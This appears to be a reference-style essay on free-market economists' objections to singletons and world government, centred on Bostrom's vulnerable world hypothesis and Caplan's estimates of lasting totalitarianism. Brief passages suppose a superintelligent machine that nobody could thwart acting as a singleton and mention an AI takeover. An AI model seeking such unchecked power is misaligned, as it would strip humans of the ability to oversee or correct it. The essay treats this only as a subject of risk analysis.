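# Libertarian economists' objections to singletons and centralized catastrophe prevention

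## The case for central control and the economists who opposed it

Global catastrophic risks are dangers that could seriously harm human well-being worldwide, such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid strikes. The gravest, called existential risks, could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Some people who study these risks think humanity may not survive its own technology while power is divided among nearly two hundred sovereign states. They argue that it may need a single world authority, or policing so effective that almost nobody can carry out a prohibited act of mass destruction. Several free-market economists in the same field answer that such an authority would itself be one of the worst catastrophic risks. The best known are Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson, colleagues at George Mason University.

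The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, made the most careful case for central control. He set it out in two papers and didn't quite recommend a world government in either.

### Singletons

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He borrowed the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It must also have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

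A world government in the ordinary sense is only one way to meet the definition. A singleton could also be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code. If a code tells its followers to favour one another, then once enough people follow it and can check on one another, everybody else benefits from joining, and the code may spread until it governs the whole world. A government of all the Earth would not count if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

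All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which each party acting for itself helps to produce a result that all of them would rather avoid. Bostrom's first example is arms races. Another is a race to colonize space that uses up the resources everyone is racing for. This example, one of the standard arguments for a singleton, relies on a 1998 model by Hanson, who is one of the leading critics of world government.

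Bostrom also listed the dangers of a singleton. When one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and better-run countries give would-be reformers a model. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. That list already includes much of the economists' objection, so they and Bostrom disagree more about how much weight to give the dangers than about whether they exist. Bostrom forecast that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that it might then last for ever, but he said explicitly that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

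### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom later argued that humanity might need something of the kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no known way to put one back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

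Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which atomic bombs are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

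Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have started guessing at the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method anyway. Banning glass might have become politically possible after a few cities had been destroyed, but by then broken panes would have been everywhere. Bostrom's "optimistic" ending has empty cities, no electricity, informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In his pessimistic ending, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build any more of them.

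The hypothesis itself is more general. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition, roughly the present one, by three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
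2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom estimates that 15 per cent is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined.

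He sorts the possible black balls into four types. In a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction becomes too easy, as in the glass-and-battery story. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use before it threatens civilization. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but civilization probably would not survive if the same five people could in a year make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

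In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do enormous damage. Nuclear strategists attribute the relative stability of the later Cold War to each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, above all from submarines. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have expected to survive relatively unharmed, and mutual fear could have driven both towards war. In a Type-2b vulnerability, the damage comes from many actors, each doing a little harm for a small gain. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, where the expected warming is 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.

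In a Type-0 case, a technology carries a hidden danger that responsible people set off by accident. The American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 shows how such a mistake can happen. Physicists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom stipulates that in a true Type-0 case the people in charge would go ahead even if they were well coordinated. A world authority therefore offers no obvious protection, since it could make the same miscalculation.

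### The two remedies, and what Bostrom claims for them

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Humanity could stop developing technology, change what people want, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He thinks a general halt to invention is unrealistic and would do so much harm that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He sees more sense in slowing particular dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but mainly as a way to gain time.

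Changing people's motives helps little against Type-1 threats. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. A simple calculation gives figures of that size. Suppose the number of such people a new weapon would require is uncertain by several powers of ten, each equally likely. Halving the number who exist lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, because log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3. The chance of disaster then drops by about 10 percentage points if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, or about 5 if it spans six.

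That leaves policing and governance. To show what sufficient policing might look like, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software screens the feed and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output in total.

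Bostrom adds global governance because domestic surveillance cannot stop a government that itself has reason to strike first. Global governance here means an institution able to forbid all states the destructive use of a technology and enforce the ban. Some threats would require both surveillance and global governance. If one person with a home laboratory could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else. The governing power need not be a federation or even fully legitimate. Bostrom says one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would in theory suffice for the narrow purpose of surviving black balls.

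The strongest part of the case is the argument for acting before a black ball appears. Despite decades under a nuclear threat that both acknowledged, the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament. A global surveillance system would take many years to build, whereas somebody could turn a published laboratory result into a recipe for mass killing within days. Bostrom therefore discusses building the system in advance and leaving it mostly idle. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and grants that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

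Bostrom claims less than people who dislike his conclusion tend to think. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He claims that if it is true, a *general* ability to survive black balls would require closing the gaps in both policing and governance. Narrower measures, such as vetting laboratory staff or limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely watched suppliers, could deal with particular dangers. The reason for stronger control carries weight roughly in proportion to the hypothesis's probability, and other considerations might outweigh it. He names several, including the danger that a bad ideology permanently captures a world government, but says that he will discuss "almost nothing" of the downsides because they are already well known.

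The paper's hypothesis includes the need to leave the semi-anarchic condition, so anyone who accepts it has accepted most of the argument for some such change. Opponents can still dispute how likely the hypothesis is to be true and how much harm leaving that condition would do.

### Caplan, Hanson and their allies

The economists who took up those questions were part of the field. Caplan and Hanson both wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), edited by Bostrom and the Belgrade astronomer Milan Cirkovic. Caplan wrote on the economics site Econlib in 2005 that the editors had asked him to contribute and that most of the other authors were natural scientists. In his chapter, he argues that lasting totalitarianism is a catastrophic risk and that world government would make it more likely. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out in their introduction that a person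 can take that danger seriously and still favour certain new forms of global governance.

Caplan has taught at George Mason University since 1997, the year he received his doctorate from Princeton. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists public choice, the economic study of politics, among his fields. His best-known work is on why voters choose bad policies.

Hanson came to economics after physics, philosophy and, according to his university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He was a research associate of Bostrom's institute until it closed in 2024. In 2018 he published a direct reply to Bostrom's vulnerable world argument, and in 2019 he co-wrote *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* with Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at the institute.

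Hanson's chapter in the 2008 book instead examines how a survivable disaster may set off a fatal collapse of trust and trade. He notes that most of the expected harm from wars and plagues comes from rare but enormous events. His proposed safeguard, which requires no authority over anybody else, is a stocked and permanently inhabited refuge, perhaps in a deep mine, with enough people to repopulate the Earth.

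"Libertarian" is a convenient but loose label for the two men, who debated each other in 2009 under the title "Liberty versus Efficiency". Still, James Hughes, a sociologist who had favoured world government since his college application essay of 1978, saw a libertarian leaning in the field at the time. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008), he complained of "a strong libertarian bias" among researchers on catastrophic risk and told them that anarchy also carries risks.

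Non-economists also joined the argument. The legal scholar Ilya Somin took up Caplan's case on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors. In a 2008 review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor found some of the book's claims about the speed of an AI takeover implausible, but added that the argument those claims support needs only an important first-mover advantage.

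### The economists' tools

Public choice economists assume that people in politics respond to incentives much as people in markets do. They do not expect a minister or an inspector to start serving the general good on taking office, so they ask what officials gain by using their power well and lose by abusing it. They apply the same reasoning to voters. One ballot almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues. According to Caplan's research, voters' mistakes lean in the same direction, so they do not cancel out and leave informed votes to decide the outcome. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* cites voter ignorance as one reason to expect a world democracy to work worse than a national one.

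Exit, the possibility of leaving, gives people good reason to choose a government carefully, because somebody who moves to a better-governed country gets the whole benefit of the choice. The threat of departure also disciplines governments even when nobody complains. The Cato Institute objects that nobody could "vote with their feet" under a world government. Exit has limits even now, as Caplan himself argued in a 2001 paper on the monopoly power of local governments. Taxes affect property values, so a homeowner who leaves a badly governed town sells at a price that already reflects how bad it is.

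Competition between governments works partly because people can leave. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Caplan argues that governments must treat people tolerably well to keep population and capital, and that running different policies side by side shows which ones work. He adds that countries can gain from economic integration without political union, since any of them can open its borders to trade without waiting for a treaty.

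Dispersed knowledge is the idea, made famous by the economist Friedrich Hayek, that the facts needed for good decisions are scattered among millions of people and no central office can collect them. Prices can gather some of these facts. Hanson has worked since 1988 on prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. If a contract that pays one dollar in the event of a war sells for 30 cents, traders put the chance of war at roughly 30 per cent. This argument against a singleton is weaker than the others, because a world authority could use such markets too. Bostrom had warned in his singleton paper against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid as a large human bureaucracy.

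Exit and competition have a different weakness as replies to Bostrom. They discipline governments whose failures mainly hurt their own subjects, but the harm from the technologies he calls black balls crosses borders. Moving to a well-run country does not protect people from a pathogen released in a badly run one. To answer him, the economists had to argue either that such technologies are less likely than he fears or that a world authority would probably do more harm than the weapons it was meant to stop.

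## Caplan's case that lasting totalitarianism is a catastrophic risk

Caplan's main objection to central control is that a world government might decay into a tyranny that nobody could remove. "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, makes this argument and is still the usual starting point for writing on the subject.

Caplan defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to remake human nature, turning ordinary, fairly selfish people into willing servants of their rulers. An authoritarian government mostly just wants to stay in power. This difference explains why totalitarian governments kill so many people. People don't want to change, so the government has to threaten them, and it makes the threats believable by carrying out a great many of them. Some people, such as those born to aristocratic parents, couldn't become what the government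 demands even if they tried, so it puts them in special prisons or murders them.

Caplan takes a standard list of totalitarian institutions from the historian Richard Pipes and traces each to the same goal. An all-embracing ideology keeps rival values from distracting people, and a single party under one leader gathers the early converts. Control of the press spreads the doctrine, while police terror and control of the army enforce it. A centrally commanded economy makes everyone depend on the state for a living. By Caplan's count, totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, including about 65 million in Maoist China, 25 million under the Nazis and 20 million in the Soviet Union.

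Caplan adds an indirect danger: totalitarian regimes may miss other catastrophes because officials are afraid to pass on warnings that sound like dissent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Caplan acknowledges, however, that totalitarian governments are good at anything that brute force and mobilized resources can achieve, such as Stalin's remarkably fast development of an atomic bomb. A world tyranny might therefore overlook a coming disaster, yet respond more forcefully than a free society to one that its leaders took seriously.

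### Why the twentieth-century regimes ended

The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's Reich survived for less than thirteen years, and both the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are inherently short-lived or whether these ended early by accident. If such regimes always collapse within a few decades, they are terrible but probably do not count as a global catastrophic risk. If these ended through bad luck, or through mistakes that later rulers could learn to avoid, a future one might last indefinitely.

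Caplan admits that there are few historical cases. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell together, so he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. He still thinks most of the evidence favours accident.

Nazi Germany is Caplan's clearest example. Once Hitler was dictator, he faced no serious opposition at home, and only crushing military defeat removed him. His generals wanted a less aggressive policy, so pressure from the regime's supporters does not explain why it entered wars it could not win. Caplan sees every reason to think that a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life.

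Stalin and Mao were less expansionist and ruled for life. Their regimes changed when somebody else took over. Caplan considers this succession problem the weak point of totalitarian government, because it is difficult to ensure that each new generation of leaders remains committed to the regime.

In the Soviet Union, Nikita Khrushchev won the struggle to succeed Stalin. He kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn publish some of his work. Communists at home and abroad heard from their own Party that Stalin had been a tyrant, and many lost heart. Other leading Communists later removed Khrushchev and stopped public discussion of the Party's "mistakes", though they did not bring back mass murder. As that generation aged, the Party found it harder and harder to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years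 to lead it. In 1985 it appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His moderate reforms got out of control, the satellite states broke away in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

China changed faster. Mao died in 1976, and Deng Xiaoping won the brief power struggle that followed. Deng reduced the role of ideology in daily life, effectively privatized farming and gradually moved towards a market economy. China remained a dictatorship, but in Caplan's terms it went from totalitarian to authoritarian.

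Caplan argues that these systems were most secure when they performed worst, contrary to the common Western belief that they changed because they did not work. Nobody came close to overthrowing Stalin or Mao while millions were starving, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He concludes that the new leaders could have kept the systems going but were no longer willing to sacrifice the lives and wealth this required. The timing counts against the idea that hardship brings these governments down directly, but economic failure could still change them slowly by discouraging their leaders, as Caplan goes on to argue.

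He also thinks the regimes could have tried much harder to solve the succession problem. The Politburo could have considered only hard-liners in 1985, and Mao could have killed Deng and everyone else suspected of sympathizing with capitalism. This would have been harder than it sounds. Caplan himself says that perhaps nobody could have foreseen Khrushchev's turn against Stalinism. Doubters who face death learn to sound like believers, so a ruler who wants a loyal heir has to choose among people who all have good reason to hide what they think.

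### Why a world state would be more stable

Caplan argues that so many successors had doubts because they could see that people in the non-totalitarian world were richer and happier. Totalitarian governments restricted contact with foreigners, but the news leaked in. The party elite were the most likely to see the outside world for themselves, so even officials at the highest levels lost faith in their own system.

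A government could respond by shutting its borders almost completely, like North Korea or communist Albania, so that potential leaders grow up with fewer foreign ideas. But totalitarian countries are bad at innovation, and one that also stops borrowing from abroad hardly progresses. Its neighbours pull ahead until they can remove its government at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian state must therefore choose between contact with freer countries, which corrupts its future leaders, and isolation, which leaves it too weak to survive. Authoritarian governments face only a mild version of this dilemma, because many provide a reasonable standard of living and a trip abroad does not demoralize their officials much.

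A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma. Its elite would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind a rival. Caplan thinks stagnation would even help it last, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid the changes that threaten us".

Caplan took much of this from George Orwell's novel *1984*, where three totalitarian powers divide the Earth and fight one another endlessly. He thinks such a world would be nearly as stable as a single state. Leaders who looked abroad would see only the same misery, and each power would only have to keep up with rivals that were also stagnating. If one fell so far behind that another conquered it, the world would be closer to unity. The danger to the system would be secession, because each new country might liberalize and make the others look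 bad.

The argument relies heavily on elites losing faith because they compare their country with richer ones, but Caplan's own evidence suggests another reason. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Economist Bryan Caplan thinks education is mostly pointless showing off*, that within weeks of Stalin's death his successors made changes they would have been shot for suggesting while he lived. Western living standards had not changed in those weeks. Stalin's colleagues had spent years in danger of arrest, so they had an obvious interest in ending the terror. The heirs of a world dictator would have the same interest, even with no richer country to envy.

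In 2008, Caplan expected the neighbours of any hermit kingdom to overwhelm it in the long run, but North Korea's ruling family has passed power from father to son twice. Later, on the Utilitarian Podcast, he said that nuclear weapons might make the regime close to immortal, and he put an 80 per cent chance on Kim Jong-un ruling until his death. If a nuclear arsenal protects a backward country from invasion, isolation is much less dangerous for its rulers than Caplan originally thought. That makes lasting tyranny more plausible in a single country, without a world government, although this would be a much smaller catastrophe than the one he set out to describe.

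### Technologies that could solve the succession problem

Caplan judges new technologies by whether they would help a regime keep its leadership loyal, so he thinks surveillance adds little to a regime's durability. In *1984*, a two-way television called the telescreen lets the police watch people at home. Real totalitarian governments had nothing like it, yet they were extremely stable as long as their leaders remained committed. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Sceptics inside the Party brought the system down, and street cameras would not have helped identify them.

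He worries much more about technologies that could find these hidden sceptics or prevent people from becoming sceptical:

- **Brain scans** might one day reveal what party members really think, and new psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them noticeably less productive.
- **Genetic tests** could exclude people with an inherited tendency towards independent thought from the party, since political orientation is partly heritable. A more ambitious government could prevent the birth of such people, or breed loyal citizens in test tubes and raise them in state orphanages.
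- **Life extension** could make the problem disappear, because a ruler who never dies needs no successor.

Caplan acknowledges the objection from Orwell's critics that fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organize. He replies that this is weak evidence about later inventions, and that sooner or later technology will probably supply what a stable tyranny needs. He adds that a population made docile by drugs or genetic engineering would not need much terrorizing, so such a tyranny might look more like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* than like Stalin's Russia.

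His view of surveillance holds for cameras that watch the general public, but less well for a system that watches everybody. The "freedom tags" in Bostrom's imagined High-tech Panopticon would record the private conversations of Politburo members as well as factory workers, including those a hidden reformer needs to have with potential allies. Caplan sounded more worried when Wiblin and Harris asked him about China's plans to score citizens partly on their loyalty to the state. He guessed that such a system would make an already totalitarian government about 25 per cent worse, and thought it a bigger step backwards for China, which had liberalized.

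Caplan and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University disagreed about how much life extension would prolong totalitarian rule. Stalin had a programme intended to make himself immortal, and Caplan told the same interviewers that if it had succeeded, there would be an 80 per cent chance of Stalin still ruling the Soviet Union in 2018. 80,000 Hours (2018), the careers organization that produced the interview, also spoke to Sandberg. As Wiblin summarized Sandberg's argument, leaders lose power fairly often before they die, so removing natural death would lengthen the lives of regimes only moderately. Caplan answered that the most totalitarian rulers almost never lose power before they die. Among his examples, the only exception he knew of was Pol Pot in Cambodia, whose government fell to a Vietnamese invasion. Hitler counts as having ruled until his death only because he killed himself as Soviet troops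 closed in on his bunker.

Even if Caplan is right about Stalin, the estimate covers only decades, and extending it to a millennium would take much more argument. An 80 per cent chance of staying in power for the 65 years after 1953, when Stalin died, implies a risk of losing power of about 0.34 per cent a year, if the risk is constant. At that rate, his chance of lasting a thousand years would be only about 3 per cent. The yearly risk might fall as a ruler eliminated his rivals, and a ruler of the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

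### The road to world government, and how to avoid it

Caplan worried that countries might gradually and peacefully unite under a world government over centuries. He did not expect this soon. He noted that recent trends favoured secession, and said on the Utilitarian Podcast that there were many more countries than fifty years earlier. But Western and Central Europe had moved perhaps halfway to a regional government without conquest, which would have seemed absurd in 1945. Trading blocs elsewhere might copy the European Union, grow into political unions and eventually merge. Britain's departure in 2020 shows that the process can also reverse.

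Caplan thought fear of global dangers could also push countries toward world government. Countries that lose hope of solving environmental problems one treaty at a time might accept a single binding policy and put economic pressure on those that refused to join. An agency strong enough to enforce the policy would end up controlling much of each member's economy. This would make world government considerably more likely, though not inevitable.

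Such fears also encourage totalitarian ideas directly. Before they take power, totalitarian movements teach that the present order is intolerable and must be changed by any means necessary. The Communists thought this about private property and the Nazis about the supposed decline of the Aryan race. Caplan suggests that extreme pessimism about the environment could one day justify a "Green totalitarianism". Preventing totalitarianism may therefore conflict with preventing the other catastrophes in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book. Robert Wright, whose book *Nonzero* Caplan quotes, asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, to inspectors looking for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking because it ignores the risk that the authority employing the inspectors might become totalitarian.

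Caplan grants that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without drastic action, but he thinks people have a poor record of identifying such emergencies. He points out that many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century grew rich, while many that waged total war on it choked off growth and starved. This example supports caution about economic planning better than caution about pandemics or weapons, because poverty does not suddenly kill everyone while a government waits.

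Despite the risk of totalitarianism, Caplan would not ban research on the brain, genetics or ageing, because the direct benefits are enormous and bans would be very hard to enforce. He calls it madness to make everyone die of old age to avert a small risk of secret police a thousand years from now. He wants individuals to be free to use new technologies, and he wants close scrutiny of governments that use them. A government that could choose children's genes might select for obedience, he argues, whereas parents would want healthy and clever children but differ about almost everything else, so the population would remain diverse.

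Politically, Caplan wants countries to stay separate for the usual economists' reasons, that people can leave and governments can experiment, and he sees protection from totalitarianism as a further benefit. He thinks xenophobia may be the main barrier to world government at present, but he does not want to rely on it. He would rather have historians publicize the crimes of Lenin, Stalin and Mao as widely as those of Hitler, and teach the link between centralized power and totalitarianism as they have taught the link between racial hatred and genocide. He admits that people may not listen. In the 2018 interview, his only further practical suggestion was to vote for boring politicians with no new ideas.

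### Bostrom's objection

Caplan reports in a footnote an objection that Bostrom sent him by letter while he was writing the chapter. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect humanity from a totalitarian world government better than the present system does, because it could stop any aspiring tyrant from conquering the world, which nobody has the power to do now.

Caplan answers that major steps towards world government will happen democratically or not at all. If so, a democratic world government isn't needed to prevent an undemocratic one from forming. The only danger is that the democratic one could later turn totalitarian, with no free country left as a safety valve. In the same footnote, he dismisses Bostrom's suggestion that one country might subjugate the rest through a breakthrough in nanotechnology or artificial intelligence. He argues that nobody could keep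 such a monopoly for long enough.

The disagreement depends on whether a lasting tyranny is more likely to arise through the conquest of a divided world or through the decay of a democratic world government. Bostrom's objection succeeds if conquest is more likely, assuming that a democratic world government would reliably prevent it. Caplan treats the chance of conquest as negligible and the chance of decay as "at least modest".

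Caplan seems to have changed his mind about half of this. On the Utilitarian Podcast, he said it would be amazing if anyone could establish a world government without a third world war, and that three more world wars would be a fortunate outcome. He meant this as a reason not to try. But a state that conquers the Earth in a series of world wars has not begun democratically, so the footnote's answer does not apply to it, and Bostrom can ask again what would stop the winner from being a tyrant.

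### Caplan's estimates

Caplan ends by estimating the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more. Economists like to ask one another for such estimates with the question "What's your *p*?" He doesn't think anybody has the definitive figures, but he thinks explicit ones make a debate clearer. If somebody calls two risks "serious", nobody can tell which worries them more until they say 2 per cent for one and 0.1 per cent for the other.

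| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None beyond what he knew when he wrote | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and reproductive freedom prevails | 3% |
| The same technology arrives, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

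These figures also imply a probability of no more than 20 per cent for a single world state. If the entire 5 per cent came from futures with only one country, the probability of such a future would be 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20 per cent, and any risk in other futures would lower it. This is hard to reconcile with Caplan's statement that over a few centuries world government "seems likely to gradually emerge". If he thought it even 50 per cent likely and kept the 25 per cent figure, his overall estimate would have to be at least 12.5 per cent. He may have been using "world government" loosely there, to include a union whose members still count as separate countries.

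A more exact figure needs two assumptions that Caplan doesn't supply. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the number of countries will not fall, and a 2 per cent risk of lasting world totalitarianism if it falls but stays above one. Let *s* be the chance that it falls to one. Then

0.25*s* + (0.001 × 0.30) + 0.02(0.70 − *s*) = 0.05

This simplifies to 0.23*s* = 0.0357, so *s* is about 15.5 per cent. Futures with a single country then account for 3.9 of the 5 percentage points. Raising the assumed risk in the middle cases from 2 to 5 per cent lowers the implied chance of a single country to about 7 per cent.

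The genetic estimates give a similar result. If cheap screening were certain to arrive, an overall risk of 5 per cent would mean that Caplan gave reproductive freedom about a 71 per cent chance (5/7) of prevailing over regulation.

### How much a world state would have to prevent

Caplan puts the risk of lasting totalitarianism at 25 per cent if the world becomes one country and 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall. If the difference of 24.9 percentage points is the extra risk humanity takes on by uniting, a world government would have to reduce other risks enough to offset it.

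If lasting totalitarianism is exactly as bad as extinction, a world government would be worth having only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 24.9 percentage points over the same period, for example from 40 per cent to below 15.1 per cent. If the chance started below 24.9 per cent, even a world government that eliminated it entirely would not be worth having. One that eliminated half of the extinction risk would be worth having only if that risk started above 49.8 per cent. If it eliminated nine tenths, the threshold would fall to about 28 per cent.

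These thresholds quantify Caplan's concession about a humanity that is otherwise doomed. Someone who accepts Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, and thinks devastation nearly certain without central control, could accept all of Caplan's estimates and still favour a world state. If the total risk of extinction is only 10 per cent, however, those estimates rule out favouring a world state, as long as the two outcomes are equally bad.

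Lasting totalitarianism and extinction may not be equally bad. The required reduction in extinction risk is 24.9 points multiplied by the badness of totalitarianism relative to extinction. If totalitarianism is half as bad, the required reduction is about 12.5 points. If it is a tenth as bad, the reduction is about 2.5 points, and if it is twice as bad, 49.8 points. If it is more than about four times as bad, even certain extinction would be preferable to the added risk of totalitarianism.

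In 2008 Caplan wrote that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and quoted a long passage from *1984* about a world of endless fear and cruelty. Ten years later, he told Wiblin and Harris that 1,000 or 10,000 years of totalitarian rule was "not bad" compared with humanity's permanent extinction, though still a pretty bad outcome. The two remarks concern different lengths of time, and his 5 per cent estimate covers both. A thousand years of tyranny would be appalling, but civilization could still recover and flourish for a million years afterwards, whereas permanent tyranny would rule out recovery.

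A deeper problem with the calculation is that 24.9 points is a difference between conditional probabilities, not the effect of a decision to unite. Caplan's 0.1 per cent is close to true by definition, because a world government of any kind is hardly possible if the number of countries never falls. In the futures where the number falls to one, the tyranny may have come first. For example, a totalitarian state could conquer every other country without any of them agreeing to unite.

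Suppose, for example, that a quarter of single-country futures begin with conquest by a tyrant and carry a 70 per cent risk of lasting totalitarianism, while the rest begin with peaceful union and carry a 10 per cent risk. The average risk is (0.25 × 70) + (0.75 × 10) = 25 per cent, which is Caplan's figure. Yet people deciding whether to unite peacefully would face a risk of only 10 per cent, and the break-even reduction would fall from 24.9 points to 9.9. Caplan could have rejected this example in 2008, when he thought that world government would begin democratically or not at all. He has since said that world government would take world wars, which makes the example harder for him to reject.

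A common cause can mislead in the same way. A devastating plague might frighten countries into uniting and also make their citizens accept extreme measures, so tyranny would be more common in united worlds even if union did nothing to cause it. The genetic estimates have this problem too. Caplan puts the risk with cheap screening at 3 per cent if reproductive freedom prevails and 10 per cent under heavy regulation, but a society that protects reproductive freedom for centuries probably protects many other freedoms, which may explain much of the difference.

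The estimates are not enough to determine how dangerous a particular treaty or institution would be, though this does not show that centralization is safe. Few proposed measures would create a world state. If a measure raised the chance of one by a single percentage point, then even if the full 24.9-point difference applied, it would add about a quarter of a percentage point to the risk of lasting tyranny, or roughly 1 chance in 400.

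### How others took up the idea

In August 2008 Caplan wrote on Econlib that he had read all of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book without being scared, and that only nuclear war gave him pause. He repeated his 5 per cent estimate but said he was not worried that campaigns to stop climate change or asteroid strikes might lead to tyranny. He added that readers who feared for their own futures were taking him too seriously.

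Caplan distinguished risks worth studying from risks worth worrying about. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million threat to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion, so research with a tiny chance of removing it can easily pay for itself. But he thought no sensible person worries about one-in-a-million odds for their own family. His own estimate for lasting totalitarianism is far higher, at 5 per cent over a thousand years, or about 0.5 per cent a century if spread evenly. The main reason to be calm about it is that he expects the danger to arrive centuries from now. A reader commented on the post that the end of civilization would also prevent a future that might last billions of years.

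That longer view is common in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice from that perspective, gradually came to recognize "stable totalitarianism" as a problem to work on. In the 2018 interview, Wiblin called it a medium-sized global catastrophic risk and said hardly anyone in the movement was working on it.

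Hilton (2022) built *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a short 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, around Caplan's chapter. Hilton thought the risk much lower than 5 per cent because most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be perpetual. Part of this disagreement is about definitions, since Caplan required totalitarianism to last only a thousand years. The profile also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who would count a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if it destroyed almost all of humanity's potential. If it ended with that potential intact, Ord would call it a dark age. Hilton accepted Caplan's warning about world government but thought that some increase in global cooperation was probably worth the risk.

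In his 2024 rewrite of 80,000 Hours' profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century: a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody tries, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds. The result is about 0.3 per cent. Caplan's 5 per cent covers a period ten times as long. Repeated for ten centuries, Clare's estimate would come to about 3 per cent.

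Neither number deserves much confidence. According to Althaus, a researcher who commented on Clare's article, its first version put the risk at about 1 in 30,000. The current figure is about ninety times higher. Althaus also questioned one of Clare's reasons for optimism, that other countries would unite against an aspiring world tyrant. Autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. Althaus agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control the whole future, but thought the chance of one permanently controlling a significant part of it might be more than 1 per cent.

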